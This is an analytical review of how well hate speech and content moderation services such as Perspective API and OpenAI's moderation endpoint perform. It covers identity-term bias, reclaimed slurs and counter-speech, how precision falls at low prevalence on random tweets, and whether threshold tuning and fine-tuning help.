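The auditors did this for 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores of all five services on both sets. The effect was particularly strong for "gay", with an average difference of −0.24. A shift of that size would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5.

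Terms for women and Black people had small effects, while Latinx terms often lowered the score. The false alarms on texts about Black people may therefore come more from slurs and dialect than from the word "Black". OpenAI's endpoint appeared the least biased of the five services. Amazon's had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, although it had some of the lowest error rates overall.

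### Which words produce the errors

The auditors then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each text's score among its words. A word's share is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the text's words could be added.

Suppose a service scores an empty text 0.05, "gay" 0.45, "friends" 0.03 and "gay friends" 0.35. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if the text is empty and by 0.32 if it already contains "friends". The Shapley value of "gay" is the average of the two, 0.36. Adding "friends" lowers the score by 0.02 if the text is empty and by 0.10 if it already contains "gay", so its Shapley value is −0.06. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full phrase and the empty text.

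A 20-word post has more than two quintillion possible word orders, so software estimates the average. The auditors still needed over a million queries to analyse just the texts in HateXplain and ToxiGen that the services had misclassified.

On ToxiGen, the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms included "gay", "Chinese" and "Muslim". For Perspective, they included "queer" and "black". Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to the abuse OpenAI missed, and "lucky" and "protect" contributed to the abuse Perspective missed.

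Two of the auditors also read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses from all five services and assigned each a likely reason. The table gives the main reasons for OpenAI and Perspective.

| Error | Likely reason | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Neutral mention of a group | 15% | 6% |
| False alarm | Slur in a harmless context | 13% | 23% |
| False alarm | Description of a hateful topic without support for it | 12% | 16% |
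| False alarm | Reclaimed slur | 10% | 0% |
| False alarm | Dialect | 7% | 5% |
| False alarm | Counter-speech | 6% | 9% |
| False alarm | The text is hateful and the dataset's label is wrong | 10% | 13% |
| Miss | Implicit hate | 19% | 24% |
| Miss | Hate that looks like neutral description | 15% | 20% |
| Miss | Unfamiliar name for the group | 12% | 8% |
| Miss | Positive words | 6% | 8% |
| Miss | The text is not hateful and the dataset's label is wrong | 12% | 11% |

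The auditors judged at least one in ten of these errors to be a mistake in the dataset. The categories also overlap, and when both auditors coded the same texts, their agreement was good but far from perfect. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed slurs probably means that the auditors assigned such posts to the broader slur category, since Perspective often flags them in other tests.

### How the same habit causes both kinds of error

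A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it was meant to insult use it with pride or affection. Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting it. The next table shows how a service that depends on particular words would treat one example of each, along with an insult that names no group. The posts and numbers are invented. The score starts at 0.05, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5.

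| Post | What it is | Words that raise the score | Words that lower it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "happy pride to all my fellow queers" | Reclaimed slur | queers +0.55 | happy −0.04 | 0.56 | False alarm |
| "saying gay people are disgusting is never ok" | Counter-speech | gay +0.26, disgusting +0.34 | ok −0.03 | 0.62 | False alarm |
| "lovely street until those families moved in. you know the ones" | Implicit abuse | those +0.03 | lovely −0.04 | 0.04 | Miss |

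Most readers would see that "fellow" shows the first post's author belongs to the group, that "never ok" reverses the meaning of the second post, and that "you know the ones" invites the reader to think of a minority. The imaginary service gives those phrases no weight. No threshold would classify all three posts correctly, because the abusive one scores lowest.

A model can learn to flag a phrase as hateful, even on its own, if most of the training examples containing it are hateful. Markov and colleagues found that OpenAI's model could classify the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful and four were safe.

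### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how often Perspective made such errors. It contains 3,728 short test sentences of 29 types, each designed to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless.

Perspective caught almost all the explicit hate, but it also flagged 58 of the 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. It flagged 146 of the 173 sentences that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it, and 115 of the 141 that condemned such a remark without quoting it. It did worst on sentences that denied something hateful, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die, flagging 128 of 133.

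It did better on neutral statements that only named a group, with an accuracy of 84.1%. Its accuracy was only 54.0% on positive statements, such as a declaration of love for a group.

Röttger and colleagues found no systematic bias between target groups in Perspective, although the results above suggest bias. Its accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups they tested: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Two academic models in the same study did show such a bias.

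This finding is compatible with the audit's word-swap results because the comparisons differ. HateCheck compares minorities and women with one another, whereas the audit compares "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". A service could treat all seven groups equally and still score each higher than a majority group. In addition, more than two thirds of the HateCheck sentences are hateful, so overall accuracy depends mostly on detecting hate and could hide differences in false alarms.

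### Older evidence on LGBTQ speech and African-American English

Jigsaw knew about identity-term bias early on. In evaluations it published in 2018, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. In their review of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published this failure and then ran a public competition on the problem, which few commercial providers would do. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) says Perspective improved greatly in the three years after its 2017 launch, partly in response to such criticism.

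Dias Oliva and colleagues studied drag performers' tweets in 2021 and found that Perspective still flagged LGBTQ speech and reclaimed slurs disproportionately. Drag performers often exchange mock insults as a sign of affection, and a classifier that relies only on the words can easily mislabel these as abuse.

African-American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many Black Americans. Studies from 2019 and 2021 found that toxicity classifiers flagged it more often than other English, and Hartmann and colleagues report the same for Perspective. One cause may be that annotators who don't know the dialect mistake ordinary phrases for insults, and the model learns from their labels. But Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, has not disclosed who its annotators were, so outsiders can't determine whether the bias comes from the annotators, their instructions or the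 choice of texts.

All these studies predate the model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022, so their figures no longer describe the service. The 2024 audit suggests that the problem persists, since the auditors attributed 5% of Perspective's false alarms and 7% of OpenAI's to dialect. Those percentages are shares of each service's false alarms, so they don't measure how often it flags harmless posts in African-American English.

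### OpenAI's attempt to reduce the bias

An early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues tried to correct this with synthetic sentences that combined a negative description with different subjects. They labelled a sentence that called an ethnic group selfish as hateful and the same sentence about a black blanket as safe, so the model could no longer rely on the word "black" or "selfish" alone.

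Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised average precision for hate from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision measures detection of all hate, not the treatment of particular groups, so this improvement doesn't prove that the bias fell. When the team trained the model with the method that favours features common to public and production text, adding the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.491 to 0.476. Without that method, adding 60,000 labelled examples of real traffic produced a much larger gain, raising the score to 0.843.

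OpenAI's team said it could not fully remove the bias. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the sexual score. But OpenAI did well in the audit's word-swap tests, which suggests that its efforts to reduce bias had some effect.

OpenAI's training data included examples from HateCheck, so HateCheck is a poor independent test of OpenAI's endpoint. The model could score well because it memorized the test sentences.

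### Limits of the audit

The audit's error rates don't carry over directly to a real platform. If 1% of a platform's posts were hateful and OpenAI's service made errors at the same rates as on HateXplain, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The real share would probably be much higher, because most harmless posts on a platform contain no slurs or identity terms, while many harmless posts in a hate speech dataset do. A later section covers results on an ordinary day's tweets.

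The auditors say all four datasets are balanced, but their accuracy figures for HateXplain fit a set in which about 59% of posts are hateful. That imbalance would affect precision but not the two error rates.

Part of ToxiGen is machine-written, and the auditors disagreed with its labels more often than with the labels on the real posts. Its sentences may also differ from the implicit hate that people write. But miss rates were also high on SBIC, which consists of real posts, so synthetic text probably doesn't fully explain the misses.

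The services and datasets also define hate differently. For each service, the auditors chose the categories that best matched a dataset and used the highest score among them. Perspective's included profanity and insult, so some of its false alarms on HateXplain may be rude posts that attack no group. The audit also predates OpenAI's current model, which was released a month after the last experiment ended.

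### Newer tests

A second audit asked how much more often services flag harmless text when it concerns a particular identity. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, used seven datasets to test Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Google Cloud, a version of Llama Guard and a system from Anthropic. For each group, they calculated

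suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts.

If a service flags 10% of all harmless texts and 15% of those about disability, its suppression ratio for disability is 1.5. The ratio was generally above 1 for seven of the nine groups in the study, including men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. Mentioning an identity can therefore raise the risk of a false alarm even if the group is not a minority.

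The services tended to wrongly flag texts about disability as self-harm or health content, texts about LGBTQ people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. Turning off the hate category would therefore not prevent all of these errors. The services also made more of these errors on traditional user posts, such as tweets, than on text meant to represent AI-generated stories.

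Two studies from 2026 focus on reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 Black, LGBTQ and female annotators judged 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here the slur for gay men) and the b-word. They decided whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if its author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if the author did not.

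The team compared the share of annotators who answered "yes" with Perspective's identity attack score. For posts with the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 when not, so Perspective's scores were much closer to annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40, even when it paraphrased a song. One high-scoring post used the f-word in its British slang sense of "cigarette".

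The gaps were 0.18 and 0.22 for the b-word, and 0.31 and 0.30 for the f-word. The team deliberately chose posts that another classifier scored very high or very low, so the size of these gaps may not apply to ordinary posts. The annotators also disagreed a great deal. On whether to report a post by a group member, Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.20 for any of the slurs. Even a platform that asks the affected community for labels will therefore not get a single correct answer for every post.

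*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested OpenAI's current model on the same posts. The newer model still makes both kinds of error. It gave high harassment or hate scores to many posts that annotators considered reclaimed, while it gave many derogatory posts with the b-word low harassment scores and hate scores near zero. The paper also attributes written explanations to OpenAI's endpoint, but that endpoint returns only scores and flags, so the explanations probably came from a different model.

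The same study tested whether a clearer policy would help ShieldGemma, a Google safety model that takes its rules from a prompt. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it flagged fewer reclaimed posts but became more likely to miss real abuse.

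## How do the services perform on an ordinary day's tweets?

Perspective API detects hate speech far less reliably on an ordinary day's tweets than on test datasets. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a random sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. Its average precision in English was 95.1% on HateCheck's short test sentences, 58.9% on academic datasets and 10.1% on the random tweets.

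Much of this drop occurs because hate speech is rare. On average, 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, whereas more than two thirds of HateCheck's sentences are. Even a service with the same error rates on both would have much lower precision on the tweets.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a service receives N posts, of which a share p is harmful. If its recall is r and its false positive rate is f, it flags r × p × N harmful posts and f × (1 − p) × N harmless ones. Precision is the harmful share of all the flags, so N cancels out:

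precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

The table applies this to a service with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Perspective did slightly better than that on the Civil Comments dataset (figures in the previous section).

| Prevalence | Correct flags per 100,000 posts | False alarms per 100,000 posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 39,200 | 2,550 | 94% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
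| 0.7% | 560 | 4,965 | 10% |

The first row matches X-Sensitive, where about 49% of tweets are sensitive because its creators searched for them by keyword. The last row matches the prevalence of hate speech on Twitter, 0.7%. F1 falls from 86 in the first row to 18 in the last, although the service is the same. To reach 90% precision at 0.7% prevalence with the same recall, the service would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.06%, which means wrongly flagging one harmless post in 1,600.

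When half the posts in a dataset are harmful, the harmless ones are often unusually difficult, so a classifier's false positive rate may be lower on ordinary posts. A recent test on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, shows how little this can help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's safety classifier, on two sets of 1,000 posts. Many of the posts included images, which the model also received. One set was random, and annotators judged 2.7% of its posts unsafe. The other contained posts that Bluesky had already labelled as problematic, and annotators judged 83.7% of them unsafe.

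Llama Guard's precision was 93% on the posts Bluesky had labelled and 9% on the random ones. Precision fell even though the model wrongly flagged a smaller share of the harmless posts in the random set, about 11% compared with 20%, judging by the published flagging rates. Its recall also fell, from 53% to 42%. Two much stronger general models, which had Bluesky's full policy in their instructions, were also less precise on the random posts. Gemini 3.5's precision fell from 88% to 55%, and GPT-5.6's from 87% to 31%.

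Bluesky's own system made the opposite trade-off on the random posts, with 100% precision and 12% recall. Bluesky uses the commercial service Hive to label sexual content, graphic media and self-harm, while people label rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The published recall figures for this set are all consistent with a total of 24 unsafe posts, so the system probably found three. This shows that it misses many unsafe posts, but three correct flags are far too few to establish that it never raises a false alarm.

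### A random sample of one day on Twitter

HateDay draws on all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period. Tonneau and colleagues removed the retweets and randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, for a total of 240,000.

Three annotators read every tweet and labeled it hateful if it attacked a person or group over a characteristic such as race, gender or politics, offensive if it contained insults, threats or swearing without such a target, and neutral otherwise. Each tweet received the majority label. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but this is weak evidence of agreement on hate speech, because almost any two readers will agree that a mundane tweet is neutral.

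Hate speech made up 0.2% of tweets from Kenya, 0.4% of those in English, 1.0% of those in German and 1.7% of those from India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

The team tested Perspective's identity attack attribute, which is the closest to their definition of hate, and up to five open models for each language or country. They did not test OpenAI's endpoint. The table gives average precision in percent, with 95% margins of error for Perspective's results on HateDay.

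| Sample | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, HateDay | Best open hate speech model, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 | 5.8 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 9.0 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 | 16.0 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 19.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 ± 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 | 11.6 |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4 | 6.5 ± 3.8 | 1.9 |
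| United States | 58.9 | 12.3 ± 3.4 | 9.8 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Nigeria | 44.1 | 8.6 ± 6.5 | 30.9 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 ± 6.1 | none available |

The paper's appendix gives 52.9 instead of 58.9 for English academic datasets, which makes no difference to the conclusion.

Perspective had the highest score everywhere except in German, where it was effectively tied, and in Nigeria. The Nigerian model had an advantage because the HateDay annotators' instructions drew on the definition used to train it. Two small general language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, scored only 4.6 and 3.5 on English tweets, but the method put them at a disadvantage. The team asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and scored the tweet by the share of "hateful" answers. This allows only four different scores, too few to rank 20,000 tweets well.

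Perspective's score of 10.1 on the English tweets is about 25 times what a random ranking would score (about 0.4). On HateCheck, a random ranking would score around 70. The gap between 95.1 and 10.1 therefore greatly exaggerates how much worse Perspective is at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones.

For someone who has to act on the flags, however, the low figure matters more. No threshold gave the best model both precision and recall above 50% in any of the twelve samples, and the highest F1 was 47%, for India. Perspective also did badly in a study of incivility in congressional tweets, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, where its F1 was at most 33% at any threshold.

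### How far the results can be trusted

Random sampling makes HateDay realistic, but it leaves few hateful tweets to test on. The Kenyan sample has 31, and the English sample has about 80, based on a prevalence of 0.4%. The English result could plausibly be from 6.6 to 13.6. That range is far below the academic result, but it overlaps with the ranges for Arabic, Indonesian and Kenyan tweets, so the ranking of these four samples means little. French, Spanish and Indian tweets have higher scores, and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

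HateDay covers only the text of tweets from one day, shortly before Twitter changed owners. An election or a terrorist attack could change the amount of hate and its targets. The tweets were about ten minutes old when researchers collected them, so anything Twitter removed sooner is missing.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used 540,000 tweets from the same day, which annotators labeled according to Twitter's own policy. It tests a different definition of hate but can't show how results vary over time. Average prevalence was 0.29% across the eight languages and 0.19% in English. The policy doesn't list politics as a protected characteristic, which probably explains most of the decrease from HateDay. In German, 66% of the hate in HateDay was political, and removing it lowers prevalence from 1.0% to 0.34%,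 close to the follow-up's 0.25%.

Perspective's average precision for English was 11% in the follow-up, about the same as before. This time it was the best specialised model in all eight languages, including German, and it also came first in Nigeria, with 5%.

The follow-up also suggests that prevalence isn't the only reason for low scores. Hate was more than twice as common in Arabic tweets as in Portuguese ones, yet Perspective's average precision was 8% in Arabic and 21% in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure is based on only 32 hateful tweets, but prevalence doesn't explain the difference, since higher prevalence tends to raise average precision.

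### Which tweets cause the errors

Offensive tweets are the largest group of false alarms. In the HateDay study, they made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In English, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the top of the ranking, so most of the tweets that Perspective scored as most hateful were not hate speech. Insults and swearing are so much more common than hate that many offensive tweets reach the top of the ranking even if the service mistakes only a modest share of them for hate.

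Some of the highest-scoring neutral tweets quoted hate to question it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans". A few others were one or two letters different from a hateful tweet, such as a complaint about emigration that would be hateful if the word were "immigration".

Others were replies that might be hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the message they answered. This problem is bigger on Twitter than in many test sets, since 57% of the random tweets in the follow-up's language samples were replies.

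Tonneau and colleagues also looked at the hateful tweets that the best model ranked outside the top 1%. Compared with hate in general, these misses contained more political hate in ten of the twelve samples and more hate about gender in seven. They also included more tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

The team suggests that models miss political hate because researchers have built few datasets about it. Across the twelve samples, the best model did better where the targets of academic datasets resembled the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. This evidence is useful for deciding what data to collect, but it comes from only twelve points, and Jigsaw trained Perspective mainly on its own data. Some of the missed political hate may also reflect a difference in definition, because Perspective's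 attribute concerns attacks on "identity" and it is debatable whether support for a party is an identity.

In the follow-up, GPT-5.1, a much stronger general model, was given a definition of hate but no labelled examples, and it still reached high recall only with very low precision. Its instructions probably caused some of the false alarms, because they counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, which is broader than Twitter's policy.

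### How much people would have to read

Low precision matters less if people check the flags before anyone removes a post. The cost is then the share of all posts that they have to read, which follows from the definition of precision:

share to review = recall × prevalence / precision.

In the HateDay study, people had to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 1% caught only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most samples. Results were worst for Turkish, where reviewing 10% caught only about 40%.

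A site with 10,000 posts a day could manage this. If it resembled Twitter, about 70 of its daily posts would be hateful. At the follow-up's assumed speed of 100 tweets an hour, someone could read the 100 highest-scoring posts in about an hour and would find 14 to 28 of the hateful ones. Reading the top 1,000 would take them ten hours, and they would find roughly 50 to 60.

Ten percent of a day's English tweets was 5.1 million. Reading them would take about 6,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day, even if only one person read each tweet. If those readers found 80% of the hate, about one in 31 of the tweets they read would be hateful.

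Tonneau and colleagues are more optimistic in the follow-up because they aim to reduce how many people see hate rather than find every hateful tweet. About two thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% received 80% of all such engagement. They therefore simulated moderators who start with tweets with both a high hate score and high early engagement.

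In this simulation, Twitter's reported staff would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% of this engagement across all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost about twice as much.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The team assumed three people would read every tweet, which raises the cost because many platforms use fewer. However, the simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented. Real moderators would see those numbers only after the exposure had happened.

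Both studies support using Perspective to choose which tweets people review first. In the follow-up, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, someone reviewing only those top-scoring tweets would read about 22 for each hateful one, compared with about 345 in a random order.

### Rarer kinds of harm

For the follow-up, annotators also checked 80,000 of the random tweets for scams and for adult content, meaning pornographic, explicit or strongly suggestive posts. The next table shows their results alongside the figures for hate and two figures that Markov and colleagues reported for prompts sent to OpenAI's models. The last column again assumes 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

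| Content | Source | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Random tweets | 1.6% | 21% |
| Hate, HateDay's definition | Random tweets | 0.7% | 10% |
| Hate, Twitter's policy | Random tweets | 0.29% | 4% |
| Scams | Random tweets | 0.18% | 3% |
| Self-harm | Prompts to OpenAI's models | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| Violent hate | Random tweets | 0.025% | 0.4% |
| Hate with threats | Prompts to OpenAI's models | 0.017% | 0.3% |

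Adult content ranged from 0.4% of French tweets to 5.5% of Turkish ones, and made up about 1% of English ones. Sexual content makes up 9.7% of X-Sensitive, so even this fairly common category is probably several times rarer in a real stream of tweets than in the dataset, although the definitions differ. The scam figure is less certain because the annotators often disagreed about what counted as a scam.

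There appear to be no published estimates of how common drug or self-harm posts are in a random sample of tweets. The OpenAI figure is a poor substitute, since people write prompts and tweets for different reasons. If self-harm tweets were about as rare, measuring a service's recall on them would be very expensive, because researchers would have to label 150,000 random tweets to find 60, the number in X-Sensitive's test set. Even the follow-up's 240,000 random tweets in eight languages included only 60 violent hateful ones, and just one of those was in English.

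The example service described earlier had 67% recall and a 3.8% false positive rate for self-harm. Its F1 of about 46 was close to OpenAI's on X-Sensitive. At a prevalence of 0.04%, those rates give a precision of 0.7%, or one real case in about 140 flags. Ordinary tweets are easier to classify than X-Sensitive's harmless ones, so the real false positive rate should be lower. Even if it were ten times lower, about 14 of every 15 flags would still be wrong.

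## How much does adapting a model to the task help?

Adaptation helps a lot when a service's threshold is wrong or a category is missing, but much less when people disagree about what belongs in the category. On X-Sensitive, the best adapted model distinguished sensitive tweets from harmless ones far better than any unadapted service, but it was no better at finding attacks on people. Newer general language models come close to the adapted model's overall score with only written instructions.

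The table lists four ways to adapt a model, from least to most demanding. The last, fine-tuning, means training an existing model further on labelled examples of the task. The costs are rough figures based on the studies discussed below.

| Method | Labelled posts needed | Main cost | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a threshold for each category | A few hundred, more for rare categories | Moderators' time | Using a spreadsheet |
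| Prompting a general language model | Enough to test it, plus a few examples if wanted | About a cent per post for a leading model | Clear writing, basic programming |
| Giving a written policy to a classifier built to follow one | Enough to test it | A graphics card (GPU) to run the model | Exact policy writing, running a model |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands | Labelling, often thousands of dollars | Machine learning |

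### Setting thresholds on a small sample

Suppose a forum's moderators label 200 posts and find that 20 concern self-harm. They also send the posts to a service with a self-harm category. The next table uses invented scores to show the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Self-harm posts flagged, of 20 | Other posts flagged, of 180 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% | 30% | 44 |
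| 0.3 | 11 | 3 | 79% | 55% | 65 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 73 |
| 0.02 | 19 | 30 | 39% | 95% | 55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the service misses 14 of the 20 harmful posts. But ten of those 14 score above 0.1, and only eight of the 180 other posts do, so the service ranks the posts well and the threshold is too high. Moderators can check whether the same is true of their own sample by sorting it by score. A lower threshold will catch the harmful posts if they cluster near the top, but no threshold will work if they are scattered through the list.

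The threshold with the highest F1 isn't always the right choice. A forum that sends flagged posts to trained staff might prefer 0.02, since its staff would read 49 posts and find 19 of the 20 that matter. A forum that deletes posts automatically would need a much higher threshold.

A sample this small gives only a rough answer. The 95% margin of error for a recall of 80% on 20 posts is about 18 points, and the threshold that looks best does so partly by chance. Choosing the threshold on one part of the sample and measuring its errors on the rest is safer. The precision figures also apply only if self-harm posts make up 10% of the forum, as they do in the sample. If moderators had added self-harm posts to the sample and the true share were 1%, precision at a threshold of 0.1 would be 15%.

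Good ranking doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory threshold exists, either, as Tonneau and colleagues found for hate speech in random tweets.

No threshold can create a missing category. Suppose someone tries to find drug posts with a profanity score, and drug posts swear exactly as often as other posts. Whatever the threshold, the service flags the same share of both groups. Recall r then equals the false positive rate f, and the formula for precision at prevalence p reduces to

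r × p / (r × p + r × (1 − p)) = p.

This is the precision of choosing posts at random.

### One threshold for every category

Many customers use a single threshold, such as 0.5, for all categories. Son, Lew and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* that this often fails because scores for different categories aren't on a common scale. A score of 0.42 may be high enough to act on in one category and too low in another.

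The method replaces each score with its rank among all the scores for that category. It then adjusts all the thresholds together to raise recall while keeping precision above a target. This takes a few seconds and leaves the underlying model unchanged.

They tested it on a Korean hate speech dataset with nine categories and compared it with a "bespoke" model trained for the exact policy. The table shows the best recall at each precision target for automatically removing harmful posts.

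| Target precision | 0.5 for every category | Tuned thresholds | Bespoke model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| 95% | Missed the target | 85% | 87% |
| 97.5% | Missed the target | 74% | 79% |

Tuning the thresholds, which required no training, performed almost as well as a bespoke model. The comparison may slightly favour the tuned thresholds, because the team seems to have chosen and scored them on the same texts.

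Son and colleagues also used 23,596 items from Azar, a social app, that professional moderators had labelled. At 98.5% precision, the method's recall was 6.5% higher, in relative terms, than with thresholds the company's experts had set by hand. Most of the benefit therefore comes from replacing one default threshold with any sensible set of separate ones, which experts who know their platform can set without the method.

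### Fine-tuned and prompted models on X-Sensitive

Antypas and colleagues fine-tuned three models on their training tweets. Two of them, RoBERTa and TimeLM, have the same design and 355 million parameters each (the numbers a model adjusts in training). RoBERTa had already been trained on general text, and TimeLM on 154 million tweets. The third, Llama 3 8B, is a general language model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

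They also prompted general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, either with instructions alone (zero-shot) or with instructions and some labelled examples (few-shot). The table gives F1 for each category and macro F1 in the last row, and includes the best unadapted service for comparison.

| Category | Best service | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | TimeLM, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot |
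|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Sexual content | 81.0 | 85.8 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Conflictual language | 64.0 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| Spam | 53.0 | 61.2 | 59.1 | 26.2 | 64.8 |
| Drugs | none | 53.9 | 48.9 | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| Self-harm | 46.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 53.2 | 41.9 |
| Sensitive or not | 72.0 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 83.3 |

Llama 3 8B gives the clearest measure of how much fine-tuning helps, because the team also tested it without it. Fine-tuning raised its macro F1 for "sensitive or not" from 75.0 to 85.6. Adding a handful of examples to the prompt instead did not help a model of this size, leaving the score at 74.9.

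Training on tweets also helped. TimeLM scored 84.4 and RoBERTa 82.4, and the two models differ only in their training text. TimeLM is less than a twentieth of the size of Llama 3 8B but scored only 1.2 points lower, which makes it a good option for anyone with modest hardware.

Fine-tuning improved on the services by eight points for spam and five for sexual content, but by less than two for profanity. On conflictual language, all three fine-tuned models scored below Perspective API, which wasn't trained on the dataset. Jigsaw trained Perspective on millions of labelled comments, mostly about this kind of behaviour, and fine-tuning on a few thousand tweets apparently wasn't enough to match it.

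Drugs and self-harm are the categories in which customers most need help, and zero-shot GPT-4o had the highest score on both. Scarce training data is one likely reason. Judging by the category shares, the training set has about 150 to 180 self-harm tweets and 200 to 230 drug tweets. But it has about as many spam tweets, and fine-tuning worked better on those, perhaps because crypto advertisements resemble one another more than posts about wanting to die do.

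The test set is also small, with about 78 drug tweets and 60 self-harm tweets. GPT-4o's 11-point lead on drugs is about as large as the margin of error for recall, and its lead of under three points on self-harm could easily be chance. These results therefore don't prove that prompting is better for the two categories, but they do show that several thousand labelled tweets were not enough to make detection reliable.

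### Is the case for bespoke training as strong as it looks?

Antypas and colleagues conclude that general models such as GPT-4o perform 10–15% worse than fine-tuned ones, which they say shows the value of training on specialised data. This is true of zero-shot GPT-4o on the "sensitive or not" task, where the gap is 9.9 points, or 12% of the higher score. With examples in the prompt, the gap is only 2.3 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points on 2,000 tweets, so this smaller gap is barely distinguishable from chance.

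When models had to name the categories, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B averaged 67.3 over the six sensitive categories and zero-shot GPT-4o averaged 62.2. This gap comes entirely from spam, and GPT-4o leads by 69.4 to 68.5 on the other five.

GPT-4o also had less information than the annotators, who had definitions and worked examples. The zero-shot prompt for naming categories gave only the categories' names, and the name "spam" doesn't indicate that X-Sensitive counts many promotional posts about cryptocurrency as spam. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's spam score rose from 26.2 to 64.8.

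The "sensitive or not" prompt was misleading in a different way. It described a tweet as sensitive if it "treats topics like self-harm, drugs", but the annotators' guidelines excluded tweets that only talk about drugs. A model that followed the prompt and flagged a news report about fentanyl would therefore have been marked wrong.

### Learning the annotators' conventions

A fine-tuned model learns both what drug posts or insults look like and how strictly a particular group of annotators judged them. X-Sensitive applies a label only if no annotator votes against it, so many tweets that most people would call sensitive count as harmless. A model trained on thousands of these decisions can learn not to flag such tweets, while a general model that wasn't trained on the labels will tend to flag them.

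The few-shot results support this explanation. Giving GPT-4o a few examples raised its score on "sensitive or not" by 7.6 points, about three quarters of the gap to the best fine-tuned model. A few examples can show the model what this dataset counts as sensitive, but they can't teach it much about English or drugs.

More evidence comes from the errors of newer models. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on X-Sensitive in 2026, its accuracy was 84% and it found 94% of the sensitive tweets. About half the tweets are labeled sensitive, so it must also have flagged roughly a quarter of the others. GPT-5.2 was similar, with 82% accuracy and 92% recall. Most of the errors counted against these models are therefore tweets that they flagged but the dataset labels as not sensitive. Someone would have to read those tweets to learn how many are real mistakes.

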